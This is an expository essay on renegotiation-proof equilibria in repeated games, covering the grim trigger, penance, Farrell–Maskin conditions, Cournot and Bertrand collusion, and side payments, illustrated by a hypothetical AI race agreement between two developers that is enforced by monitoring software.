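# Renegotiation-proofness: why agreements that the parties can jointly revise lose credibility

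## Why would a punishment that both sides prefer to waive fail to deter?

Game theorists and contract theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would never jointly prefer to replace the rest of the plan, whatever has happened so far. Economists formalised the idea in the 1980s, with colluding firms as a standard example. It matters most for punishments, because a threat deters only if a would-be violator expects someone to carry it out, and two parties who can jointly revise their agreement may well drop a punishment that hurts them both.

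Suppose two rivals, either companies or states, are building advanced AI systems and sign a race agreement, which limits how fast each may go. Neither is sure the other would respond to a breach, so they automate the response. Software monitors both sides, and if it detects a breach by either, it permanently lifts the limits on both without a further human decision, and the race resumes. Because monitoring software makes mistakes and circumstances change, the rivals can alter or cancel any term, including the punishment, if both sign.

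A joint right to revise an agreement can undermine deterrence because the injured party may not want to veto a waiver of the punishment. This weakness is harder to see than that of a unilateral right, which would let a violator cancel its own punishment. A joint right looks much safer because any waiver requires the injured party's consent.

### The game between the rivals

Game theorists would usually model the rivals' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Each player chooses whether to cooperate, which here means keeping to the limits, or to defect, which means exceeding them. The economists Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, used the following payoffs,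 with rival A's number first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A gains 1 by defecting whatever B does, getting 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if B defects. The same is true for B. So both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is Pareto-dominated, meaning some other available outcome is better for every party.

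Because the rivals meet repeatedly and each can see what the other did before, they are playing a repeated game, in which a player can respond to a breach in a later period. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period relative to the present one. A payoff of 2 in every period is then worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it makes little mathematical difference if δ is read as the probability that the game continues for another round. That may be the more natural reading for an AI race, because a rival that thinks the contest will soon be over has a low δ, however patient its managers are.

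The players must also not know in advance which round is the last. If they did, they would both defect in that round, since no punishment could follow. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

### The threat of permanent defection

The simplest threat that could hold the agreement together, which textbooks call the grim trigger, is to cooperate until anyone defects and then defect forever. The machines in the example carry out this threat by permanently freeing both rivals from the limits. John Nash described the strategy in his comments on a draft of Flood's 1952 report, and saw that it is an equilibrium for both players to follow it if the game has no fixed end.

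Does it deter? A rival that complies gets 2 in every period, worth 2/(1 − δ) in all. A rival that breaches gets 3 once and 0 ever after, worth 3. Compliance is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

*Lecture 5* of Magazinnik's game theory course at MIT gives the general rule. The threat of permanent defection deters if the discount factor δ is at least (*c* − *a*)/(*c* − *b*), where *a* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *b* from mutual defection and *c* from defecting against a cooperator. Her example is a trade agreement between two economies that get 10 each under free trade and 4 each in a trade war. A country that puts up barriers alone gets 12, so the threat of a permanent trade war is enough once δ reaches 1/4. These thresholds are not demanding, so permanent defection is a strong deterrent on paper.

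A threat can be frightening and still be a bluff, so theorists also ask whether the parties would want to carry it out after a breach. The standard test is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten defined and defended in 1975. A plan passes if no party would gain by departing from it alone at any point, including points reached only after a breach. Permanent defection passes because, after a breach, A expects B to defect in every period no matter what A does. If A cooperates for one period, it gets −1 instead of 0 and changes nothing later. So A defects, and so does B, for the same reason.

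The wording of the threat matters here more than one might expect. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes, compares two versions for a similar table. If each player reacts only to the *other's* defections, the plan fails the test. The violator's partner has done nothing wrong yet, so the plan tells the violator to go back to cooperating in the next period, just when the partner starts to punish, and the violator would rather not. If any defection, one's own included, ends cooperation for both, the plan meets the test, provided that the players are patient enough. (With Slantchev's payoffs, where mutual defection still yields 1, that means a δ of at least 1/2.)

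### What a waiver does to the threat

Now suppose the parties can talk after the breach. A has defected and collected 3, leaving B with −1. The agreement prescribes 0 for each of them in every later period, but both would prefer 2. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, a short companion piece, Farrell and Maskin (1989) imagine this conversation, in which the injured party proposes to overlook the breach "just this once" and carry on cooperating.

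B has good reason to agree to a waiver, a decision not to carry out the punishment after all. Punishing A will not recover what B lost from the breach. From this point on, B gets 0 if it insists on the punishment and 2/(1 − δ) if it agrees to the waiver, or 20 when δ = 0.9.

A can work this out before it breaches. The table shows what A expects from each course, counted from the period of the possible breach:

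| A's course | Payoffs | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply throughout | 2, 2, 2, … | 2.86 | 4 | 20 |
| Breach, punishment follows | 3, 0, 0, … | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Breach, both waive | 3, 2, 2, … | 3.86 | 5 | 21 |

The bottom row beats the top row by exactly 1 at every discount factor, because the two streams differ only in the first period. No amount of patience closes the gap. The reasoning runs as follows:

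1. The rivals agree that any breach ends cooperation for good.
2. After a breach, neither rival gains by departing from the punishment alone: it would get −1 instead of 0.
3. Both gain by departing from it together: each would get 2 instead of 0.
4. They can talk, and they can change the terms if both agree, so they depart from it together.
5. A rival that is tempted to breach foresees this, expects 3 now and 2 afterwards, and breaches.

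The threat therefore holds if only one party wants to abandon it, but fails if both do. B can also make the same calculation as A. If both expect every breach to end in a waiver, each gains 1 by defecting in every period, whatever the other does. Both then defect from the start, and the agreement they wanted to preserve never gets started.

The parties would not carry out a milder punishment either, at least if it still takes the form of mutual defection. Suppose the rivals defect for one period after a breach and then return to cooperation. With the payoffs above, this deters if δ is at least 1/2; with two periods of defection, about 0.37 is enough. But even one period of defection gives B 0 when it could have had 2, so B would still rather waive the punishment, and so would A. Lengthening the punishment does not help. Under permanent defection, A would lose 2/(1 − δ), counted from the period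 after the breach, and B would lose the same amount. Greater patience therefore increases B's reason to forgive as much as it increases A's reason to fear the punishment.

A waiver may be likely but not certain, because the parties may fail to agree or one of them may be too angry to sign. Suppose they waive the punishment and go back to cooperating with probability *q*, and otherwise defect forever. The threat then deters if δ is at least 1/(3 − 2*q*). This threshold is the familiar 1/3 with no chance of a waiver, 1/2 with an even chance, and about 0.83 with a nine-in-ten chance. Deterrence fails at every δ only when the waiver is certain. Much therefore depends on how reliably real parties forgive, which can't be determined from the payoffs.

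### The charge of inconsistency

Farrell and Maskin objected to how theorists chose among the equilibria of repeated games. These games usually have a great many equilibria, good and bad, and theorists tended to assume that the players would settle on a good one. The natural justification is that the players talk before they start and would not agree to something worse for both of them. But they could also talk later, and if negotiation leads to an efficient outcome on the first day, renegotiation should do so on the day after a breach. Magazinnik notes in passing that, under the grim trigger, players whose cooperation has broken down cannot renegotiate to restore it, though they clearly have an incentive to do so.

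The objection is that the threat of permanent defection is inconsistent. Suppose the threat works, so both rivals believe they can sustain cooperation. If one of them then breaches, they face the same game as on the first day, with the same payoffs and the same endless future. Whatever made cooperation sustainable at the start still does, so the rivals have no reason to give it up because one of them cheated once, and they will not carry out the threat. But that threat was supposed to be what made cooperation sustainable.

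The threat of permanent mutual defection therefore cannot sustain cooperation, though cooperation may still be possible without it.

Ray's (2006) lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, which share their title with the 1989 paper, describe a game that two players play twice. They can reach an excellent outcome worth 4 to each, but a player who cheats on it gets 5. There is also a good outcome worth 3 each and a poor one worth 1 each, and neither player would gain by deviating alone from either of these. The players can therefore plan to choose the excellent outcome in the first round, then the good one if both comply or the poor one if somebody cheats. Complying is worth 4 + 3δ and cheating 5 + δ, so the plan works if δ is at least 1/2. Ray then asks, "what if we cannot turn off the conversation?" If the players can talk again before the second round, they are unlikely to settle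 for 1 each when they could have 3 each. Cheating is then worth 5 + 3δ, more than the 4 + 3δ from complying, so the plan fails. The players get 3 each in the first round instead of 4 because they are free to renegotiate before the second.

The argument assumes that the day after a breach is just like the first day, which may be false. After a breach, the parties may no longer believe in cooperation. Farrell and Maskin admit that the role of history is a delicate matter. If the past had no influence on what the players do next, no threat could work, and repeating the game would not support cooperation. In their view, history may determine which of several continuations the players follow, as long as none of these is worse for both players than another, but it cannot make them follow one that they jointly regard as a mistake.

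Farrell and Maskin's approach is reasonable, but there are others. *Reneging and Renegotiation* models players who distrust the promises of someone who has cheated early in the game. In some games this distrust allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach does, but in others it rules out efficient outcomes even for very patient players. The model is somewhat relevant to AI developers, because they know far less about each other than the players in these models do and would learn something from a breach.

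Distrust can make the threat credible again, but between patient rivals it takes a great deal of it. Suppose B thinks that A, once forgiven, will either comply from then on or breach again immediately, and that a second breach would end cooperation for good. With the payoffs above, B does better to forgive if it thinks the chance that A will comply is above (1 − δ)/(3 − δ). That threshold is 20 per cent at δ = 0.5 and just under 5 per cent at δ = 0.9. So when the alternative is a permanent race, even a very suspicious party should be willing to try again.

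Theorists have not agreed on how to incorporate renegotiation into repeated games. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes the task as a longstanding challenge. They disagree mostly about which alternatives the parties would regard as credible when they renegotiate, and much less about whether a punishment that is bad for everyone is problematic.

### Agreements with and without an outside enforcer

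In the cases so far, only the parties themselves uphold the agreement. Theorists call such a game non-cooperative, meaning that the players can talk and make plans, but nothing binds them to what they said. The agreement therefore holds only if it is self-enforcing. Both rivals can waive the punishment without any formal step, by going back to the limits after a breach.

Other agreements have someone or something outside the parties to enforce them. A court can order damages, and the rivals' software can lift the limits. The enforcer carries out the agreement's default terms unless the parties agree to replace them, so a punishment goes ahead if they do nothing. Under a self-enforcing agreement, a punishment takes place only if the parties carry it out themselves, period after period. The two settings are easy to confuse because the parties may end up cancelling a punishment in both.

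The machine helps when a party would lose its nerve at the time of punishment, because that party no longer has to carry the punishment out. But permanent defection never had that weakness, since each party was willing to carry it out given what the other was going to do. The threat failed because both parties preferred to call it off, and they still can, because the machine cancels the punishment if both sign. If the rivals can sign quickly and at no cost, the punishment lasts only until they do.

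An outside enforcer does change the negotiation, because the punishment is already running and B can ask for something in return for signing a waiver. That makes the waiver less attractive to A than the one in the table, which A gets without giving anything in return.

Deterrence also depends on the rules about consent. Farrell and Maskin assume that a renegotiation needs the agreement of all players, and that the old plan has no further force once the players have left it. They contrast this with Peter DeMarzo's 1988 work, in which the original plan is a social norm that any player can insist on returning to at any time. A waiver then lasts only as long as everyone involved continues to benefit from it. Under that assumption, for a class of two-player games, sufficiently patient players can again sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than that player could guarantee alone. It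 is hard to say which assumption better describes agreements among people. In a machine-enforced agreement, the choice is partly a matter of design, because someone has to specify whose signatures the software will accept and whether the old terms can come back into force.

### Where the failure stops

This argument applies only to mutual-harm punishments, which leave both the punisher and the violator worse off than a waiver would. The trade war is one example. The rivals' software is another, because it responds to a breach by reopening a race that both rivals wanted to avoid.

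A punishment that leaves the injured party better off can still deter, because that party will refuse to waive it for nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the violator can be punished by having to keep to the limits for a while when the injured party does not, which gives the injured party 3 per period instead of 2. Farrell and Maskin report that with punishments like this, the players can sustain mutual cooperation at exactly the same discount factors as if renegotiation were impossible, a result they credit to Eric van Damme. But in most games, including market-sharing games between two firms, the prospect of renegotiation shrinks the range of outcomes that threats can support.

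## Which punishments would the parties still carry out?

Farrell and Maskin's test for which punishments survive renegotiation applies to whole plans. A plan for a repeated game specifies what the parties will do after every possible history, so it has many continuations, such as one for when everybody has complied, one for the day after a breach by A, and one for the day after B failed to punish that breach. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) if none of its continuations is strictly better for both parties than another. Otherwise, the parties would switch to the better continuation whenever the plan called for the worse one. They could hardly doubt that the better one was workable, because their plan already relies on it.

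B. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently reached the same condition and published it in the same 1989 journal volume under the name "internal consistency".

The threat of permanent defection fails the test, because both rivals would prefer the endless cooperation in the same plan to endless defection. But a plan to race forever whatever happens passes, because it has only one continuation, so the parties have nothing within the plan to switch to. A WRP plan can therefore be a bad one, and several theorists have proposed stricter tests. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, report disagreement about how to strengthen the condition, but little disagreement that a plan must at least meet it.

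### What the injured party must get

Farrell and Maskin's main theorem reduces the test to a few inequalities about a single period. Take an agreement that gives A and B average payoffs of *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub> per period, each more than the party could guarantee itself whatever the other did. Let *a*<sup>A</sup> be the pair of actions, one for each party, that they use to punish A. Write *g*<sub>B</sub>(*a*<sup>A</sup>) for what B earns from that pair, and *c*<sub>A</sub>(*a*<sup>A</sup>) for the most that A can earn by cheating on its own punishment, that is, by choosing its best reply to B's action. Then sufficiently patient parties can sustain the agreement in a WRP equilibrium if there is a pair *a*<sup>A</sup> with

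*c*<sub>A</sub>(*a*<sup>A</sup>) < *v*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>B</sub>(*a*<sup>A</sup>) ≥ *v*<sub>B</sub>,

and a pair *a*<sup>B</sup> that does the same with the roles reversed.

The punishment must hold the violator below its normal payoff even if the violator resists, and the injured party must do at least as well while punishing as it did under the agreement. Mutual defection meets only the first condition. In the rivals' table, it holds A to 0, below its normal payoff of 2, but it also gives B 0. Having A cooperate while B defects meets both conditions, because A can get no more than 0 by resisting and B gets 3.

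These conditions suffice because the parties can build a plan from the punishment pairs. They keep to the agreement until somebody cheats. If A cheats, they play *a*<sup>A</sup> for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement. If A cheats during its punishment, the count starts again. If B fails to punish A, the parties stop punishing A and start punishing B. The punishment must last long enough for A's losses to outweigh the most it could gain by cheating in one period, but not so long that A would rather resist. Patient parties can always find such a length, because even A's best way of resisting gives it less than *v*<sub>A</sub>. As the punishment proceeds, A's prospects climb back towards *v*<sub>A</sub>, while B's either fall back towards *v*<sub>B</sub> or stay where they are. No point in the punishment is therefore better for both parties than any other, and B would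 not gain by agreeing to let A skip ahead.

The conditions are also nearly necessary. Every WRP equilibrium has a continuation that is worst for A, and if several are equally bad for A, we can choose the one that is best for B. A cannot gain by cheating in the first period of this continuation, even though no worse continuation can follow. Cheating must therefore yield A no more than this worst payoff, which is itself no more than *v*<sub>A</sub>. B must get at least *v*<sub>B</sub> from the continuation as a whole, since otherwise both parties would prefer to return to the agreement. B must also get at least *v*<sub>B</sub> in the first period. If B got less, the rest of the continuation would be better for B than the whole. It could not also be better for A, because both parties would then prefer to skip to it. It would therefore be just as bad for A and better for B, and we would have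 chosen it instead. The necessary conditions differ from the sufficient ones only in allowing A's payoff from cheating to equal *v*<sub>A</sub>, while the sufficient ones require it to be strictly lower.

The necessary condition applies at every discount factor, as Kivinen and Kuzmics point out, so patience cannot make a punishment credible if it leaves the injured party worse off. Promising to compensate that party at the end of a long and painful punishment is not enough, because that party must be no worse off from the first period of the punishment.

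The published proof contained a mistake that went uncorrected for almost three decades. The proof has the parties randomise between actions to produce the agreed payoffs, and it assumes that they can reach a certain point on a line this way. They could reach it if they flipped a shared coin, but in this model each party has to flip its own. *A Note on “Renegotiation in Repeated Games”* (Günther, 2017) gives a game in which this step fails. Each party has two options, and the four outcomes pay (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 0). The parties can average 2.5 and 1 by varying their actions over time, but they can't reach the point that the proof needs by flipping separate coins.

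This counterexample refutes the step but not the theorem, because a different punishment works in the same game. Günther at first believed that the original conditions were sufficient. Two years later, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) gave a correct proof under slightly stronger conditions in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*. According to Kivinen and Kuzmics, the added condition is that at least one of the two injured-party inequalities is strict, so at least one party must profit from punishing the other. The problem arises only for payoffs that the parties cannot produce in a single period by randomising separately. Mutual cooperation between the rivals needs no randomising, so the correction does not affect it.

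### Penance

In a punishment that theorists call penance, the violator has to cooperate for a time while the injured party does not. Suppose the penance in the race agreement lasts one period, after which both rivals return to the limits. If the violator refuses, both exceed the limits in that period, and the violator still has to do the penance in the next period.

With the rivals' payoffs, a single period of penance is enough:

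| | Payoffs | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A, from the period of the possible breach* | | | | |
| Comply | 2, 2, 2, … | 2.86 | 4 | 20 |
| Breach, then do penance | 3, −1, 2, 2, … | 2.96 | 3.5 | 18.3 |
| *B, from the period after the breach* | | | | |
| Insist on penance | 3, 2, 2, … | 3.86 | 5 | 21 |
| Waive it | 2, 2, 2, … | 2.86 | 4 | 20 |

A gains 1 by breaching and loses 3 in the following period, when it gets −1 instead of 2. The breach brings no net gain if 3δ ≥ 1, that is, if δ is at least 1/3.

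Submitting to penance gives A 1 less now than defecting would, but cooperation then returns, so penance is worth −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ) to A. If A refuses for one period, it gets 0 and faces the same penance a period later. Since delay only discounts the value of penance, A submits as long as that value is not negative, which again requires a δ of at least 1/3. The two thresholds are the same because, in this table, the gain from cheating on a cooperator equals the loss from cooperating with a defector. With other payoffs they may differ, and the parties would have to adjust the punishment.

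B's payoff is exactly 1 higher if it insists on the punishment than if it waives it, whatever the discount factor. So A can propose skipping the punishment, but it has nothing to offer that B would want, at least as long as the two can trade only their actions.

The equilibrium has a weakness, because B prefers penance today to a waiver today but prefers a waiver today to penance tomorrow. At δ = 0.9, a waiver is worth 20 to B, and penance that starts one period late is worth 0.9 × 21, or 18.9. The same ordering holds at every δ below 1. If A could convince B that it was going to refuse, even for a single period, B would give in. The equilibrium excludes this because A expects B to hold out and so has no reason to refuse, and B knows it. This reasoning is consistent, but it depends on each party's confidence in what the other expects, and a violator with a reputation for stubbornness might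 well upset the equilibrium.

Theorists did not recognize at first that penance can sustain cooperation. Before Farrell and Maskin published their 1989 paper, one of them circulated notes on renegotiation in 1983 and 1984, and early versions claimed that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma was not renegotiation-proof. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that it can be. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself, using punishments from which the punisher always profits. Farrell and Maskin acknowledged the correction.

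With the payoffs in the table, cooperation needs no more patience than it would if the rivals could not renegotiate. A can always secure 0 by defecting, so no punishment can push it lower, and even the harshest one cannot deter a breach when δ is below 1/3. At δ = 1/3, one period of penance lowers A's discounted payoff to exactly 0, so it is as severe as any punishment can be, and B earns 3 while administering it.

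### Games in which renegotiation has a cost

In the prisoner's dilemma, the injured party earns 3 while punishing. No agreement that leaves the other side anything above 0 could give the injured party more than about 2.67 in the long run, so it profits from punishing however well the agreement treats it. In most games, however, the injured party does not always profit from punishing, and the more a party gets from an agreement, the less willing it is to disrupt that agreement to punish somebody.

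In Farrell and Maskin's version of Cournot duopoly, for example, two firms each choose how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 2 minus total output. By colluding, the firms can earn at most 1 in total. If they could not renegotiate, sufficiently patient firms could sustain any division of that profit that gave each a positive share.

Suppose B punishes A by flooding the market. If B produces *q*, A can earn at most (2 − *q*)²/4 by resisting, and B earns *q*(2 − *q*) if A produces nothing. To hold A to 1/9, B must produce 4/3 and earns 8/9. So if the agreement gives A exactly 1/9 and B 8/9, B is just willing to punish. If A's share is only 1/16, B must produce 1.5 to hold A to that share and earns 0.75, less than the 0.94 or so it gets under the agreement. B would rather forgive A, so A can cheat without being punished. Collusion that divides the full profit survives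 renegotiation only if each firm gets more than 1/9 of it.

The requirement is stricter in Bertrand duopoly, where firms set prices and customers buy from the cheaper one. Whatever price B sets, A can undercut it slightly and take all of B's profit. B therefore cannot earn more from a fixed price than A could earn by resisting, and no collusion would survive if the firms used only fixed prices. B can instead choose its price at random while A prices itself out of the market, so that A doesn't know what price it has to undercut. If B keeps A's best expected profit down to π this way, B can earn at most π(1 − log π), where log is the natural logarithm. That is enough to make B willing to punish A if A's share of the full profit exceeds about 0.318, and the same minimum applies to B's share.

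An equal split survives renegotiation in both markets. Renegotiation rules out lopsided agreements because the party with the large share will not enforce them. Rivals of very unequal strength may need a lopsided agreement, so this result is less reassuring for them than the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

A variant of stone-scissors-paper is the extreme case. The winner of a round gets 1 and the loser 0, and if both players make the same choice, both get 0. In the only equilibrium of a single round, the players choose at random, tie a third of the time and average 1/3 each. They could avoid ties by taking turns at winning, for an average of about 1/2 each. But whatever the players are doing, each one's best reply earns at least as much as the other is getting. An agreement that punishes player 1 without a loss to player 2 must therefore give player 1 at least as much as player 2. The same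 applies to punishing player 2, so both must get the same amount. This is true after every history, and since no continuation may be better for both than another, all continuations must be worth the same. The agreement therefore can't make a cheat worse off, so the players can only repeat the one-round equilibrium, however patient they are.

Kivinen and Kuzmics found a less artificial case. An expert repeatedly advises a decision-maker who has no other source of information, as a senior official might advise a minister, and their interests differ a little. Ideally for the decision-maker, the expert would tell the truth and the decision-maker would act on it purely in its own interest. If the two could not renegotiate and both were patient, the decision-maker could achieve this by threatening never to listen again after one lie. But carrying out that threat would hurt both of them. By the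 theorem, a punishment for the expert that sustained the ideal outcome would have to give the decision-maker at least its ideal payoff. Only truthful advice that the decision-maker fully believes can do that, and an expert who is always believed gains by lying. To get truthful advice, the decision-maker has to compromise on how it uses it, and Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that its payoff in any WRP equilibrium stays a fixed distance below its ideal at every discount factor.

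Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that in a generic two-player game, sufficiently patient players have at least one WRP equilibrium with a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. "Generic" means that the result fails only for exceptional games, such as stone-scissors-paper, and that arbitrarily small changes to their payoffs restore it. The proof moves along the efficient outcomes from one player's favourite to the other's and uses a continuity argument to show that, at some outcome along the way, each player can punish the other without loss. That outcome need not be fair or the one the parties had in mind.

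### A stricter test

WRP compares each continuation only with others in the same plan, but parties who are already renegotiating could also consider a new plan. Farrell and Maskin therefore also define a strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) equilibrium, which is a WRP equilibrium with no continuation that is strictly worse for both parties than some other WRP equilibrium. The plan to race forever fails this test when the rivals are patient, because cooperation backed by penance is also WRP and both prefer it.

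Penance passes the stricter test because A gets −1 and B gets 3 while it lasts, and nothing the two could do would make A better off without making B worse off. For patient rivals, the SRP outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma are exactly the efficient ones. The stricter test rules out more in the Cournot market. If the punishing firm floods the market, it wastes some of the profit that the firms could earn together, and they can find another WRP plan that both prefer. The punisher can therefore produce no more than the monopoly quantity of 1. A violator can still earn 1/4 against that quantity, so each firm must get more than 1/4 of the profit, rather than more than 1/9.

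In the Bertrand market, patient firms have no SRP equilibrium, because under any WRP plan they could reach a point where both prefer another. If they never punish, they earn nothing, and both would prefer to collude. Collusion requires punishments with random prices, which waste profit, and both firms would prefer some other WRP plan to carrying them out. That plan needs wasteful punishments too, so the same problem arises again.

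This is a problem for the definition as well as for the firms, because the firms will presumably still do something. Farrell and Maskin concede that SRP may be too demanding. A plan fails the test if both parties prefer some other WRP equilibrium, even though that equilibrium may not be credible either. So passing the test is good evidence that an agreement would hold, but failing it is much weaker evidence that the agreement would not.

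However, the parties may still carry out a wasteful punishment. Farrell and Maskin show this with a game in which two firms choose between high, low and "dirty" advertising. A firm that advertises heavily against a passive competitor earns 3, but if the competitor uses dirty advertising, the heavy advertiser loses 2 and the competitor earns 2. The firms can punish a violator by having it advertise heavily while the other uses dirty advertising. Their payoffs then sum to zero, although they could have totaled 3. But the punisher earns 2, the most it could get in any WRP equilibrium. The violator would like to call off the punishment, but it can't propose a credible plan that gives the punisher more.

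### When the violator can pay

Penance is efficient only if the rivals cannot pay each other. It lowers their joint total from 4 to 2 for a period. If B waived it, A would gain 3 and B would lose 1. If A can make a side payment, a transfer of money or something else that both value, any amount between 1 and 3 in return for the waiver leaves both better off than penance would.

Suppose A breaches and then buys its way out of penance with a payment of *P* in the next period. It gains 1 now and loses *P* later, so this deters a breach only if δ*P* ≥ 1. The size of *P* depends on how the rivals bargain. If B can extract the full 3, the threshold for δ is still 1/3. If they split the gain and settle on 2, it rises to 1/2. If A has all the bargaining power and pays only 1, a breach is profitable at every δ below 1, because A gains 1 immediately and doesn't pay it back until the next period. The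 threat of penance would then no longer deter a breach, even though B would be no worse off than if it had insisted on penance.

A fine alone, however large, is not enough when no outsider collects it, as Baliga and Evans (2000) explain in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*. Suppose the plan is for the rivals to keep cooperating whatever happens, with a violator only owing money. A can then defect in every period and refuse to pay, which gives it 3 per period as long as B follows the plan. B can do the same. To deter both from defecting, the plan would have to give each at least 3 per period, or 6 in total, but cooperation yields only 4. Refusing to pay must therefore lead to a punishment other than a fine, and that punishment will waste part of the joint payoff.

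The problem is then to find a wasteful punishment that the parties will not pay each other to cancel. Baliga and Evans solve it for two players who know each other's payoffs. In their model, each player receives an income in every period and can transfer any part of it to the other. This income is more than three times as large as any gain or loss in the underlying game. Because the players can make transfers, only the actions with the highest joint payoff are efficient, which for the rivals means mutual cooperation.

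Their solution has two stages. In the period after a breach, the parties play the harsh actions that open the violator's worst WRP equilibrium, and the violator pays a fine. Cooperation then resumes, but the violator hands over nearly all of its gains from cooperation in every period. If the violator ever stops paying, the harsh period starts again.

The continuing transfers prevent a buyout. When the punishment begins, the injured party already expects as much as any WRP equilibrium would give it. Skipping the harsh period would save something for the two to share, but the injured party would agree only if promised more than it already expects, and no such promise would be credible. The advertising firms were in the same position. A single fine could not replace the stream of payments, because one period matters less the more patient the parties are, and if they were patient enough, the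 fine would have to exceed the violator's income.

Baliga and Evans use this construction to prove that an SRP equilibrium exists whenever the players are patient enough. They also prove that, as δ approaches 1, the players' joint payoff in every SRP equilibrium approaches the highest possible total. Patient players can reach any efficient division that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. Payments therefore undo simple penance but make other punishments possible, so that even games like the Bertrand duopoly, which would otherwise have no SRP equilibria, have them.

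It is doubtful how far this result applies to real rivals. The violator must keep paying indefinitely for a single breach, and must be able to afford it. Baliga and Evans accept that a punished player might refuse such one-sided terms because it found them unfair, even if refusing left it worse off, though they answer that it agreed to the terms and then broke them. They also assume that nobody is ever punished by mistake. They concede that with even a little noise, the parties might prefer a slightly less efficient agreement that needs no punishment. The possibility of mistakes matters a good deal for a race agreement that relies on monitoring software, since one false report would require a compliant rival to give up nearly everything it gained from the agreement.

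## Do parties who can talk really forgive a breach?

WRP and SRP assume that parties who can talk will move to the best continuation they believe is open to them. If they sometimes don't, even a punishment that harms both parties may deter a breach. Theorists have proposed several reasons why a party might turn down a waiver, and experimenters have observed how people respond to being cheated.

### Reasons to refuse a waiver

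David Pearce, who later pursued the approach with Dilip Abreu and Ennio Stacchetti, allowed a plan to include continuations that are worse for both parties than others in the same plan. In his 1987 version, as Farrell and Maskin describe it, the parties reject a continuation only if some other self-enforcing plan would be better for both of them even at its worst point. One way to understand this is that if the rivals forgive one breach because they prefer cooperation to a race, they will have the same reason to forgive the next, and then nothing deters either of them from breaching. Since cooperation without any punishment would not last, they can only compare their punishment with the worst point of another self-enforcing plan.

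At δ = 0.9, permanent mutual defection is worth 0 to each rival. A plan with one period of mutual defection and then a return to the limits also deters a breach, and even at its worst point it is worth 18 to each. Permanent defection therefore fails Pearce's test, because a milder punishment would have been enough. The single period of defection is much harder to fault. It fails WRP, since both rivals would rather skip it, but they cannot make it much milder, because it has to cost a violator at least as much as the breach gained. (With a shared coin, they could replace it with a 5/9 chance of one period's defection, which is as mild as mutual defection can get and still deter.)

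So on Pearce's view, a punishment that hurts both sides can survive if it is no harsher than it needs to be. Farrell and Maskin report his result that the loss from renegotiation vanishes as δ approaches 1. The weak point is the reliance on precedent, because a party that sincerely believes it is making a single exception won't worry about how that affects later threats.

Geir Asheim assumed in 1989, much as DeMarzo had, that any player can insist on going back to the original plan. In his version, a waiver can be dangerous to the party it forgives, as well as fragile. Suppose the norm calls for one period of mutual defection after A's breach, and the rivals agree to skip it. In the next period, A keeps to the limits but B exceeds them. B gets 3 and A gets −1, which is worse than the 0 A would have got under the punishment. B then invokes the norm. In Asheim's general argument, B escapes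 punishment because neither party was doing what the norm prescribed, and the norm does not punish simultaneous departures. In the rivals' game, B would not need that excuse, since the norm called for it to defect. A can foresee this and decide that accepting the punishment is safer.

The trick tempts B only if the norm soon restores cooperation. If the norm prescribes permanent defection, B would gain 1 once by invoking it and then lose 2 in every later period, so a patient B would rather honour the waiver. Asheim's mechanism therefore protects short punishments in this game but not the grim trigger.

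The theories so far leave open who offers to forgive and what happens if the other party refuses. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Mikhail Safronov and Bruno Strulovici specify both. At the end of each period, one of the two players, picked at random, may get a chance to propose a new plan for the rest of the game. If the plan is an equilibrium and the other player accepts, both players carry it out. If the other player rejects it, the existing norm determines what happens next, and it can reward the refusal. Safronov and Strulovici compare this to rewarding someone who turns down a bribe and exposes the person who offered it.

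In the rivals' game, penance can serve as the reward. Suppose again that the norm calls for one period of mutual defection after a breach by A, but that if A asks B to skip it and B refuses, A has to do a period of penance instead. At δ = 0.9, the payoffs from that point on are:

| After A's breach | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes an offer, and the punishment goes ahead | 18 | 18 |
| A proposes a waiver, and B accepts | 20 | 20 |
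| A proposes a waiver, and B refuses | 17 | 21 |

B does better by refusing than accepting. A knows this and expects 17 if it asks and 18 if it doesn't, so it keeps quiet. The rivals then go through a punishment they would both like to avoid, even though they are free to talk.

By the same logic, when B is the one who wants to forgive, the norm must deter B from making the offer by rewarding A for refusing it and making B do the penance. Equilibrium reasoning allows this, but it is hard to imagine an injured government accepting a penalty for offering to overlook a breach.

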